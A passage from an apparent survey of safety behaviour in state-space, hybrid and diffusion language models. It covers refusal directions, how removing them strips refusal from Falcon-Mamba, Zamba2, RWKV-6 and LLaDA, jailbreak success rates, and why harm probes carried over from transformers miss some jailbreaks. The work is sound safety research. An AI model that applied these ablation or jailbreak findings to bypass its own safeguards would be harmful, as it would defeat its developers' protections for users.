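# Safety behavior of state-space, hybrid and diffusion language models

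## Architectures, training objectives and the behaviors at issue

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then train it in later stages to follow instructions. These later stages include safety fine-tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Almost everything researchers know about how robust safety fine-tuning is, and how it fails, comes from transformers that write one token at a time from left to right. A transformer is a network that uses an operation called attention to move information between positions in a text.

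Several designs now compete with the autoregressive transformer. State-space models (SSMs), of which Mamba is the best known, drop attention and store earlier context in a fixed-size memory. Hybrid models combine SSM and attention layers. Diffusion language models start from blanks or random tokens and fill in the text over several passes, many positions at a time. Few experiments have tested whether the same training data gives these models the same safety behavior and the same failures as autoregressive transformers.

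The label "non-transformer" often covers state-space, hybrid and diffusion language models, but it conflates two design choices, the backbone and the training objective. The backbone is the part of a model that moves information between positions, using attention, a recurrent state, or a mix. The training objective is either to predict the next token (an autoregressive model) or to restore masked or corrupted text (a diffusion model). The two best-known open diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, have transformer backbones, so "non-transformer" fits them only loosely. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA's backbone as a "vanilla Transformer". *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dream's developers started from the weights of an existing autoregressive model, which makes Dream a converted model.

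The distinction between architecture and training objective limits what a comparison can show. LLaDA and the autoregressive transformer Llama 3 both use attention, so its presence would not explain a lower refusal rate in LLaDA. If Mamba refused less often than Llama 3, the objective would not be the reason, since both models learn by predicting the next token. Differences in training data might explain either result.

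All of these designs were in use in 2026. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a hybrid for long-running software agents, whose weights NVIDIA released in June. It has 550 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 55 billion are active for any one token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is a family of hybrids, the largest with 397 billion parameters. Google released DiffusionGemma, an open diffusion model, in June. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, call it experimental and say its output quality is below that of the ordinary Gemma 4. Mercury 3 is a commercial product that Inception launched in October. The company's *Diffusion at Scale* lists early customers using it for customer support, tutoring and web navigation. Its main attraction is speed, which Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, puts at more than 1,000 tokens a second, four to eight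 times that of small autoregressive rivals such as GPT-6 Luna.

| Backbone | Objective: next token | Objective: restore corrupted text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Llama 3, Gemma 4 | LLaDA, Dream, DiffusionGemma |
| Recurrent state | Mamba, RWKV | – |
| Both | Jamba, Qwen3.5, Nemotron 3 Ultra | – |

Mercury probably belongs in the top right cell too. *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025) described the first Mercury models as transformers that predict several tokens in parallel.

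### Backbones: attention, recurrent state and mixtures

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each position it can access, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In matrix form, the average is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d}+M)\,V$, where $d$ is the length of a key and $M$ is a mask that, in an autoregressive model, blocks every later position. The model caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens instead of summarizing them, so it can access any of them, however distant. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the computation grows with the square of that length.

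A state-space layer keeps a summary instead. In Mamba, the design that Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced, the layer updates its state at each token and then reads an output from it:

$$h_t = \Delta_t B_t x_t + e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = D x_t + C_t h_t$$

- $x_t$ is the layer's input at position $t$. The layer treats each number in the token's vector as a separate channel, so $x_t$ is a single number here.
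- $h_t$ is the state for that channel, a short list of numbers whose length never changes.
- $A$ holds learned decay rates, normally negative, and stays the same for every token.
- $\Delta_t$ is a positive step size that the layer computes from the current token.
- $B_t$ sets how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ sets how the output draws on it. Both also depend on the current token.
- $D$ is a fixed learned weight that passes the input straight through to the output $y_t$.

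The step size does most of the work. Take a state with one number and $A=-1$. If the current token yields $\Delta_t = 0.1$, the layer keeps $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90 percent, of the old state and mixes in a little of the new input. If the token yields $\Delta_t = 3$, the layer keeps 5 percent and all but starts afresh. Small losses add up, too: after twenty tokens at $\Delta_t=0.1$, only about 14 percent of what the state held remains. (The term $\Delta_t B_t x_t$ is a common simplification, which *Motif-Mamba* (2026) also uses, with the sign of $A$ reversed. Gu and Dao's exact formula gives nearly the same weight for small steps and a much smaller one for large steps.)

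Because $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the token, the layer can store some tokens and skip others. Gu and Dao call this selection, and earlier state-space models lacked it. They tested it on a toy task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among fillers. An otherwise plain network scored 18.3 percent with the older layer and 97.0 percent with the selective one. A fixed-size state can therefore retain relevant information when training has taught the layer what is relevant. But the model cannot look up information that the state has dropped, which is the most obvious reason to expect a state-space model to treat a long prompt differently from a transformer.

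Linear attention, the recurrent part of Qwen3.5, works on the same principle. The layer adds the product of each token's key and value to a fixed-size matrix, whose older contents fade or are overwritten, and multiplies the matrix by the current query to get its output.

Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024), an early large hybrid, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Four attention layers out of 32 were enough for it to retrieve single statements planted in very long texts, and its cache for 256,000 tokens took 4 gigabytes, compared with 32 for Mixtral, a comparable transformer. Qwen3.5 repeats a group of three linear-attention layers and one full-attention layer (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*). Nemotron 3 Ultra spaces its attention layers unevenly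 among Mamba-2 layers, and Zamba2 inserts one shared set of transformer blocks at intervals into a Mamba-2 stack. Because these designs differ, a result for one hybrid may not hold for another.

Mixing full attention with other layer types changes where a model's largest internal activations occur. In any large model, a few activations are orders of magnitude bigger than the rest. In ordinary transformers they stay fairly steady through most of the middle layers, but Su and colleagues found that in hybrids they peak just before each full-attention layer. In test models with one attention layer in twelve, the peak occurred there in at least 99.4 percent of cases. When the researchers deleted the four largest entries at each of these points, mean accuracy fell by 21.9 to 63.6 percent, depending on the model. These experiments did not measure refusal, but they suggest that comparing a hybrid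 with a transformer at nominally the same layer could be misleading.

### Objectives: the next token or the missing ones

An autoregressive model factors the probability of a text into a product of conditional probabilities, one per token, $p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. Training raises the probability of each actual next token given the ones before it. The model generates text by picking and appending one token at a time, and it never changes earlier tokens.

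Masked diffusion, LLaDA's method, is easiest to follow on one sentence: "The kettle is on the stove." Count each word as one token. In training, the procedure draws a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, say 0.5, and hides each word with that probability. Suppose it hides three:

The □ is on □ □

The network takes the whole masked sentence as input and outputs, for every blank at once, a probability for each word in its vocabulary. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the network gave to "kettle", "the" and "stove", then divides by $t$ to compensate for the fewer blanks in lightly masked sentences. The next draw may mask one word or all six. LLaDA can attend to later positions, so when only "kettle" is missing, it can use "stove" on its right as readily as any word on its left. Minimizing this loss also minimizes an upper bound on the negative log-probability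 of the text, which gives the procedure a firm basis for generating whole texts as well as filling in blanks.

Writing runs the process backwards. A user asks where the kettle is, and the model begins with six blanks after the question. At every pass it predicts all the blanks, keeps the predictions it is most confident of and blanks out the others again. With three passes, the answer might take shape like this:

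| Pass | Text after the pass |
|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | □ kettle is □ □ □ |
| 2 | The kettle is □ the □ |
| 3 | The kettle is on the stove |

The last pass chooses "on" and "stove" at the same time, so neither choice depends on the other. If the most likely words had been "in" and "stove", the sentence would have been wrong, and no later pass would have corrected it. Using more passes lowers that risk but takes more time. The number of passes is a setting that an autoregressive model does not have, and changing it can change a diffusion model's answers even though the weights stay the same.

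For instruction training, Nie and colleagues used 4.5 million prompt-response pairs and masked only the responses. A diffusion model can therefore train on refusal examples in the same format as an autoregressive model. However, it learns to complete a refusal from any subset of its words, rather than only to continue one from its opening words.

Some diffusion models start from random tokens instead of blanks. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, DiffusionGemma starts from 256 random tokens and can replace any of them again in later passes, whereas a masked model locks in each word it has kept. DiffusionGemma also reads the prompt with ordinary left-to-right attention and writes long answers block by block, with each finished block becoming part of the context for the next. LLaDA can also generate blocks from left to right. The distinction between the diffusion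 and autoregressive objectives is therefore less clear when the models generate text.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the training objective by comparing a matched pair, two models that differ only in the feature under study. Nie and colleagues trained such a pair at one billion parameters, a LLaDA and an autoregressive transformer with the same architecture, data and settings. The two kinds of model improved at similar rates on six tests of ability as training compute grew, but none of the tests measured refusal. Other researchers use the eight-billion-parameter LLaDA, which is not matched with Llama 3. It was pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3, and had no reinforcement learning afterwards.

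### Refusal, jailbreaks and sycophancy

A model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks, usually because the request is harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, as scored by a stated judge, and it depends heavily on which judge is used. The simplest judge searches the answer for stock phrases of apology, so it counts gibberish as a successful attack. This is a bigger problem for small or experimental models, which produce more gibberish. Because of this flaw, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, scored answers both by phrase matching and with a separate model that classifies content as safe or unsafe.

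Settings unrelated to architecture can change the rate just as much. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal inside several models and gave them 159 harmful requests. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered 22.6 percent with its default system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) and 79.9 percent without it. Qwen with 7 billion parameters answered 79.2 percent with its system prompt and 74.8 percent without it. A comparison of two architectures that doesn't control for the system prompt could therefore show a gap as large as Llama 2's from the prompt alone.

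Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a model may give the right date for a battle, then abandon it when the user confidently names a wrong one. Because sycophancy doesn't involve a harmful request, a test needs questions with known answers and a record of how the replies change with the user's stated opinion. A model could reliably refuse harmful requests and still be sycophantic, so evidence about one behavior does not carry over to the other.

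### The refusal direction

Answers show whether a model refuses. To ask whether two models refuse by similar internal means, researchers mostly use the refusal direction, which comes from Arditi and colleagues' 2024 paper. As a transformer processes a prompt, each token has a running vector of activations, to which every layer adds its output. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations of each group at a given layer $l$ and token position $i$, and subtracted:

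$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} a_i^{(l)}(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} a_i^{(l)}(p)$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}(p)$ is the activation vector that prompt $p$ produces. The calculation gives one candidate for each combination of layer and position, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

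A difference of averages always exists, so the evidence that $r$ affects refusal came from two interventions. When the researchers removed the component along $r$ from the activations at every layer and position, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added $r$ at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Both effects appeared in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all of them autoregressive transformers.

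Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed that whole families of directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. The definition of a refusal direction also varies between papers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the average over prompts the model did not refuse from the average over prompts it did. This split differs from one between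 harmful and harmless prompts whenever the model answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one.

The formula does not require attention. Mamba and hybrid layers also add their output to a running vector, so a researcher can compute the same difference there and try the same two interventions. The method is harder to apply to diffusion models. In LLaDA, every position attends to every other, so the activations over the prompt change as the response fills in. A researcher defining a refusal direction for LLaDA therefore has to specify the denoising pass as well as the layer and position.

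### Why shared failures matter

Developers can use one model to check another, for instance by screening its answers before users see them. How much this helps depends on how often each model fails and how much their failures overlap. Suppose each fails on 10 percent of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 percent, so the checker catches nine tenths of the other model's failures. It catches none if both fail on exactly the same requests.

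Some overlap is unavoidable because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose neither model ever fails on the easy half of requests, and each fails on 20 percent of the hard half. Each then fails on 10 percent overall. If only difficulty connects their failures, they fail together on 2 percent of requests (half of 20 percent of 20 percent), twice the 1 percent that multiplying their overall failure rates would give. Behavioral independence means failing together no more often than the difficulty of the inputs alone would produce. A checker with a different backbone or training objective might come closer to this than a second transformer would. But if the failures come mainly from the training data, two models that share the data will tend to share the failures, whatever their architecture.

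## Refusal in Llama, Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) computes refusal directions in transformers, recurrent models and hybrids, and tests whether the directions control refusal in the recurrent and hybrid models and whether they match across models. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that refusal is "one representation across architectures". Their experiments are good evidence that a single direction influences refusal in models without attention, but much weaker evidence about whether such models fail on the same jailbreaks.

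The five main models have seven or eight billion parameters each. Llama 3.1 and Mistral are transformers. Falcon-Mamba has only Mamba layers, with no attention. RWKV-6 also has no attention but updates its recurrent state by a different rule, and Zamba2 is a hybrid. All five are autoregressive, but they come from five organizations and differ in training text and safety fine-tuning as well as in architecture.

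### Matching two models' activations

A direction in Llama is a list of 4,096 numbers, and so is a direction in Falcon-Mamba, but the two lists don't correspond. Each network develops its own coordinates during training, and nothing makes the 200th number mean the same thing in both. When Bosco and Srinivasan compared one model's refusal direction with another's as they stood, the cosine similarity was 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. (A direct copy of a direction from LLaDA to Llama 3 also failed, probably for this reason.)

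They therefore had to learn a translation. They ran about 250 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, through both models, which gave them a pair of activation vectors for every prompt. Then they looked for the rotation that best carries one model's vectors onto the other's:

$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\;\sum_p \lVert R\,s_p - t_p\rVert^2$$

- $s_p$ is the source model's activation vector for prompt $p$.
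- $t_p$ is the target model's vector for the same prompt.
- The constraint $R^\top R=I$ means that $R$ keeps every length and angle. It can turn the space, or mirror it, but cannot stretch or squash it.

If $S$ and $T$ are the matrices whose columns are $s_p$ and $t_p$, the singular value decomposition $TS^\top=U\Lambda V^\top$ gives the solution $R=UV^\top$ in one step.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, so each prompt was a point on a map. In model A, harmful prompts lie east of harmless ones, and long prompts lie north of short ones. In model B, harmful prompts lie to the north and long ones to the west. Rotating A's map a quarter-turn counterclockwise would align both directions with B's. But if long prompts in B lay to the northeast instead, no rotation could align both, because rotation preserves angles and the two directions would be 90 degrees apart in A but 45 in B.

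Bosco and Srinivasan also fitted an ordinary linear map, which, unlike a rotation, can stretch vectors. Under that map, even a random direction from the source model could have a cosine similarity of up to 0.515 with the target model's refusal direction. Such a match therefore means little, which is why they relied on the rotation.

Before rotating, the researchers rescaled each coordinate in each model to the same spread, because some coordinates vary far more than others. Without this step, the direction they carried from Llama into Falcon-Mamba had a cosine of only 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's own, the one from Mistral had 0.35, and removing either barely changed behavior. With rescaling, the cosine was 0.998. Rescaling mildly reshapes the space, so the mapping is not strictly rigid, although this step uses no information about which prompts are harmful.

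To test the match, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using Llama's activations. They then rotated the probe into Falcon-Mamba's activation space, where its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.00. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, with each model reading a different prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.33, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

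A perfect score on this task is weak evidence because harmful and harmless prompts in standard test sets differ in wording as well as intent, which makes them easy to tell apart. A harder version used XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound harmful. The researchers held out one of its eight categories of harm at a time, so neither the probes nor the rotation had any examples from it. On the hardest category, discrimination, the target model's own probe scored 0.78 and the rotated one scored 0.75. Across the eight categories, the two probes' scores had a correlation of 0.99. Without the discrimination category, the correlation was 0.85 for the probe from Llama and still 0.99 for the one from Mistral.

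This is real evidence of similar structure, but Bosco and Srinivasan go too far in assuming that a rotation can't create a match that wasn't there. A rotation can take any single direction onto any other, but it also has to fit all the other pairs at the same time. The pairs here mixed harmful and harmless requests, and any contrast that strongly divides the prompts in both models will shape the fit. If half the prompts were in French and half in English, the same method would probably yield a transferable "French direction". The result therefore shows that both models separate harmful from harmless requests sharply, and do well and badly on the same kinds of requests, but not that they compute the difference in the same way.

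### Removing the direction

In the behavioral test, Bosco and Srinivasan checked whether refusal depends on this direction. They used a rotation to map Llama's refusal direction into each of the other backbones, suppressed it there, and gave the model harmful requests with no jailbreak. As a control, they mapped a random direction with the same rotation, removed any component along the target model's refusal direction, and suppressed what remained. They used Meta's Llama-Guard-3 classifier to judge the answers.

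| Model and place of removal | Prompts | Attack success, unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, Mamba output | 200 | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | 300 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 180 | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 180 | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Falcon-Mamba gives the clearest result. Its answers stayed coherent, and removing its own refusal direction led to unsafe answers on 41.5 percent of requests, compared with 45.0 percent for a direction from Mistral. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so removing Mistral's effectively removed Falcon-Mamba's own. The best-supported conclusion is that the finding of Arditi and colleagues extends to a model with no attention. The experiment does not explain why Falcon-Mamba still gave safe answers to more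 than half of the requests.

The RWKV-6 result is harder to interpret because removing a random direction alone raised attack success to 32.3 percent. After either intervention, the model often apologized and then complied, or fell into repetition, and the judge may have counted some of that text as harmful. Two human raters, blind to condition, found harmful help in 17 of 28 answers with the refusal direction removed and in 1 of 17 with the random direction removed. The true gap is probably wider than the table shows, but these samples are very small.

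In Zamba2, the result depends on how strongly the researchers steered against the refusal direction. At the first strength they tried, the text became incoherent, and even the random direction gave 85.0 percent attack success. They then chose the highest strength at which at least 80 percent of the answers stayed coherent, which gave the 93.3 percent. The result at a lower strength is easier to trust because every answer stayed coherent. On 60 prompts, attack success there was 60.0 percent with the refusal direction removed and 5.0 percent with the random one. Because the researchers set the strength separately for each model, the 93.3 percent isn't evidence that Zamba2 relies on the direction more than Falcon-Mamba does.

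The effect was small at Zamba2's attention output, and its confidence interval overlapped the control's, so testing only the attention layers would have suggested that the refusal direction hardly matters in this hybrid. Only 13 of the model's 81 layers have attention, and they share two sets of weights. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that most of the refusal signal builds up in the Mamba layers because there are more of them, but they didn't test this.

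The strictest version of the test, which rotates one model's refusal direction into another model, works only from transformers to other architectures. When the researchers rotated Falcon-Mamba's direction into Mistral and removed it, the judge scored 92.5 percent of the answers as harmful, but only 3.0 percent were coherent, so they discarded the result. The ordinary linear map did work from Falcon-Mamba to a transformer. Removing Falcon-Mamba's mapped direction from Llama raised attack success from 2.5 to 79.0 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for the control.

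### Where the direction can be read

Researchers can average activations in a layer's own output or in the running sum of that output and everything from earlier layers. Arditi and colleagues used the running sum. Bosco and Srinivasan found that this choice mattered a great deal when they tried to strengthen refusal.

For these experiments a probe checked each prompt and, if it registered harm, the researchers added the refusal direction to the activations throughout the answer. The prompts carried a jailbreak that presses the model to begin as though it had already agreed. Without the intervention, Falcon-Mamba and Mistral both answered about 98 percent of them. The researchers then varied the source of the direction and the place where they added it, with the same size of push, on 100 prompts per cell:

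| Direction computed from | Direction added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Fresh output | Running vector | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| Running vector | Running vector | 100.0% | 48.0% |

Where the direction was added made little difference. In Falcon-Mamba it could not have made any, because a Mamba block adds only this one output to the running vector, so the two sums are identical. In Mistral, 15.0 and 23.0 percent are within each other's margin of error, though the two places did give different results at other strengths. The source of the direction mattered much more. However, adding the direction reduced most of Falcon-Mamba's answers to repetitive text, which the judge scored as unsafe, so its 100.0 percent does not indicate widespread successful jailbreaks.

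Two further tests suggest that the fresh output's advantage does not come from information that attention or recurrence has just brought in from other positions. In both transformers, a usable direction also came from the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each position separately. In Falcon-Mamba, the researchers pushed only the term $Dx_t$, which bypasses the state. This cut attack success from 100.0 to 17.5 percent but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 13.3 to 43.3 percent.

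The researchers also used probes inside the Mamba layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts. A probe on the step size $\Delta_t$, which sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for $B_t$, 0.78 for $C_t$ and 0.99 for the layer's output. Although $\Delta_t$ carries information about harm, it does not control refusal. When the researchers replaced it with a constant, the model refused 95.8 percent of 24 harmful prompts, compared with 91.7 percent before.

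With directions from fresh outputs, the intervention lowered attack success in all five models: from 98.0 to 5.0 percent in Falcon-Mamba, 98.0 to 14.0 in Mistral, 25.0 to 0.0 in Llama, 47.5 to 27.5 in RWKV-6, and 31.7 to either 0.0 (attention output) or 5.0 (Mamba output) in Zamba2. The RWKV-6 figures come from 40 prompts and have overlapping intervals. The answers were also only 64 tokens long. At 256 tokens, Bosco and Srinivasan found no strength that both lowered Falcon-Mamba's attack success and kept its text coherent, so they demonstrated control only over how an answer begins. They acknowledge that, as a defense, the method was no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired.

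The rule that the direction must come from the fresh output is stronger than the paper's data support. Very small pushes along a direction from the running vector also worked. In Llama, such a push cut attack success from 27.5 to 7.5 percent with no loss of coherence, while a direction from the attention output, added at the same place and size, cut it only to 20.0 percent (40 prompts each). In Zamba2, the smallest push cut attack success from 36.7 to 1.7 percent, but a push 50 percent larger raised it to 88.3 percent while the text stayed fluent. The Llama direction transferred to RWKV-6 and Zamba2 also came from Llama's running vector.

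A safer reading is that directions from the running vector work only over a narrow range of strengths. In RWKV-6, the extreme case, adding the direction to the running vector at four times that vector's usual size left attack success unchanged at 47.5 percent. Adding a refusal direction at a quarter of the usual size to the time-mix output, one of two outputs in each RWKV layer, lowered attack success to 17.5 percent, while a random direction there raised it to 82.5 percent. A study that applied one method from the transformer literature to every backbone could easily report that RWKV-6 has no refusal direction.

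### Recognizing harm without refusing

The similarity between these models might come from safety fine-tuning, or the models might learn to distinguish harmful requests earlier, during pretraining on ordinary text. Bosco and Srinivasan trained probes on five Mamba models that had only been pretrained, with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99. Recurrent models, like transformers, therefore seem to learn much of the distinction during pretraining.

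Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for writing code, rarely refuses anything, even though a probe for harm on its activations reached 1.00. Amplifying the direction never made it refuse at any strength that left its text coherent. Fine-tuning still has to connect recognizing harm to refusing, and one would expect models with different fine-tuning to differ in that connection.

An earlier study also supports this. Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, compared GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter transformer, with a model they call Mamba-2, though their link leads to Mamba-2.8b, a 2.8-billion-parameter model with the original Mamba design. They compressed each model's activations on jailbreak and ordinary prompts (240 prompts for GPT-J, 400 for Mamba) and trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart. The best classifiers reached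 F1 scores, which penalize both misses and false alarms, of 94.5 percent for GPT-J and 94.2 percent for Mamba. Classifiers mostly did better with the attention and Mamba outputs than with the output of the whole layer, which agrees with the later finding about fresh outputs, but this partly reversed in the last layers.

Neither GPT-J nor this Mamba model had safety fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) extended the comparison to eight models and could separate the prompts in base models, instruction-tuned models and a version of Llama with refusal removed. However, jailbreak prompts are often elaborate role-play instructions, and neither study controlled for wording, so the classifiers may have detected style rather than harm. The 2025 study also didn't test refusal.

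It is also unclear whether the direction Bosco and Srinivasan transported represents refusal or harmfulness. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in Llama 3.1, taking harmfulness from the last token of the user's request and refusal from the formatting tokens after it. The two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged in later layers. Bosco and Srinivasan read Llama's direction at layer 14 and averaged activations over the prompt, so their direction probably mixes the two.

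Chua and colleagues examined three jailbreaks. One suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact, one did the reverse, and one suppressed both. Two models could share a representation of harm and still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, because the processing that follows recognition differs.

### Attack success without any intervention

Bosco and Srinivasan's most direct evidence on failures is the rate at which unmodified models answered harmful requests. The table collects these rates from several of their experiments. The number in brackets is how many prompts were used for the forced agreement column. Forced agreement is a jailbreak that presses the model to start its response as though it had agreed.

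| Model | Backbone | No jailbreak | Forced agreement | Persona role-play | Fictional framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Attention | 26.5% | 98.0% (100) | 63.5% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | Attention | 2.5% | 25.0% (100) | 0.5% | 19.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Recurrent | 10.5% | 98.0% (200) | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba | Recurrent | 0.0% | – | 13.0% | 56.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 3.0% | 47.5% (40) | 19.0% | – |
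| Zamba2, 7 billion | Both | 8.9% | 31.7% (60) | 0.0% | – |
| Zamba2, 2.7 billion | Both | – | 98.3% (60) | – | – |

A model's backbone predicts almost nothing about how often it refuses here. Under forced agreement, few pairs of models in the table differ more than the two transformers, and a third transformer, Qwen2.5, had a rate near zero. The two sizes of Zamba2 differ by 67 percentage points. Falcon-Mamba answered 81.5 percent of the persona prompts, while its successor answered 13.0 percent. Safety fine-tuning is the most likely reason, though these models differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

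Some of the apparent ranking is also noise. The RWKV-6 figure is 19 of 40 prompts. The paper's summary gives 100 prompts for the larger Zamba2, but its 31.7 percent must be 19 of 60, because no whole number of prompts out of 100 gives that percentage. The 95 percent confidence intervals for Llama (17.5 to 34.3), Zamba2 (21.3 to 44.2) and RWKV-6 (32.9 to 62.5) all overlap, so the order of these three is not established. Falcon-Mamba and Mistral are clearly above them.

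The measured gap between backbones can depend on the choice of judge. Bosco and Srinivasan ran an attack that optimizes its wording separately for each request, using the same settings on Mistral and Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model. With Llama-Guard as the judge, the attack success rate was 41.0 percent for Mistral and 22.0 percent for Falcon-Mamba. With ShieldGemma, a classifier from Google, the rates were 16.0 and 15.0 percent.

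The persona jailbreak gives the best hint that models with similar refusal directions can still behave differently under attack. In RWKV-6, the harm probe fired on every plain harmful prompt but on none of them when they were wrapped in the jailbreak. A Llama probe rotated into RWKV-6 also missed all the jailbreak prompts. In Llama and Mistral, the probes kept firing. RWKV-6 still answered only 19.0 percent of the jailbreak prompts, so something other than the signal the probes measured must have kept it from answering the rest. Amplifying the refusal direction against this jailbreak lowered attack success from 81.5 to 30.0 percent in Falcon-Mamba but raised it from 63.5 to 78.0 percent in Mistral.

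The comparison of probes is loose because, before the researchers retrained them, the probes in both transformers also fired on harmless prompts inside a jailbreak template, so they were partly reacting to the template. Still, the RWKV-6 result is a reason for caution about reusing a transformer's monitoring tools, since the transferred probe also failed on the attack that defeated RWKV-6's own probe. Transferring a direction does save effort, though. With 64 labeled prompts from Falcon-Mamba and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a direction from Llama caught 74.2 percent of harmful prompts in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 62.8 percent for a direction built from those labels alone.

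Even two transformers with the same training data don't fail on quite the same prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) applied the same safety fine-tuning to one-billion-parameter transformers from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They collected 20 answers per model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, recorded how often the model failed to refuse each prompt, and correlated these rates between pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.984 for two fine-tuned copies of the same pretraining run, 0.811 for separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for runs on different data.

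A correlation of 0.8 between a Mamba model and a transformer with the same training data would not be evidence that the backbone matters, because two transformers from separate runs differ about as much. It also would not show that the models share any weakness beyond the difficulty of the prompts. On a subset of prompts that combined known jailbreak templates with known requests, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average strength of each template and difficulty of each request. The gap in correlation between same-run and separate-run pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Training data had a large effect on how often models failed, accounting for 49 percent of the variance in overall failure rates, though with a wide interval of 12 to 70 percent. Falcon-Mamba and Mistral have the same overall failure rate under forced agreement, 98.0 percent. At that rate, any two models must fail together on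 at least 96 percent of a shared set of prompts, whatever their backbones.

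## Refusal in the diffusion model LLaDA

Falcon-Mamba differs from Llama 3.1 in its backbone, while LLaDA differs in its training objective. Learning to fill in refusals instead of continuing them from left to right could change how a model represents refusal internally and which part of a response determines whether the model refuses.

### One direction in three diffusion models

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) adapted the method of Arditi and colleagues to LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 (a version with further preference training) and MMaDA (a diffusion model that also handles images). They averaged activations over 128 harmful prompts that the model refused and 128 harmless ones. They ran each prompt through the model once, with no response attached, so they didn't have to choose a denoising pass.

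The researchers computed a candidate direction at every layer for each formatting token just before or after the user's request. They tested the candidates on 32 other harmful prompts and kept the most effective one. While the model answered 100 new harmful requests, they removed the component along that direction at every layer, position and pass. They counted answers containing stock refusal phrases and had Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, rate each answer.

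| Model | Measure | Unmodified | Removed: direction read after the request | Removed: direction read before the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Refusal phrase | 97% | 0% | 4% |
| LLaDA | Rated safe | 99% | 16% | 19% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Refusal phrase | 98% | 7% | 6% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Rated safe | 100% | 19% | 20% |
| MMaDA | Refusal phrase | 26% | 16% | 12% |
| MMaDA | Rated safe | 50% | 31% | 25% |

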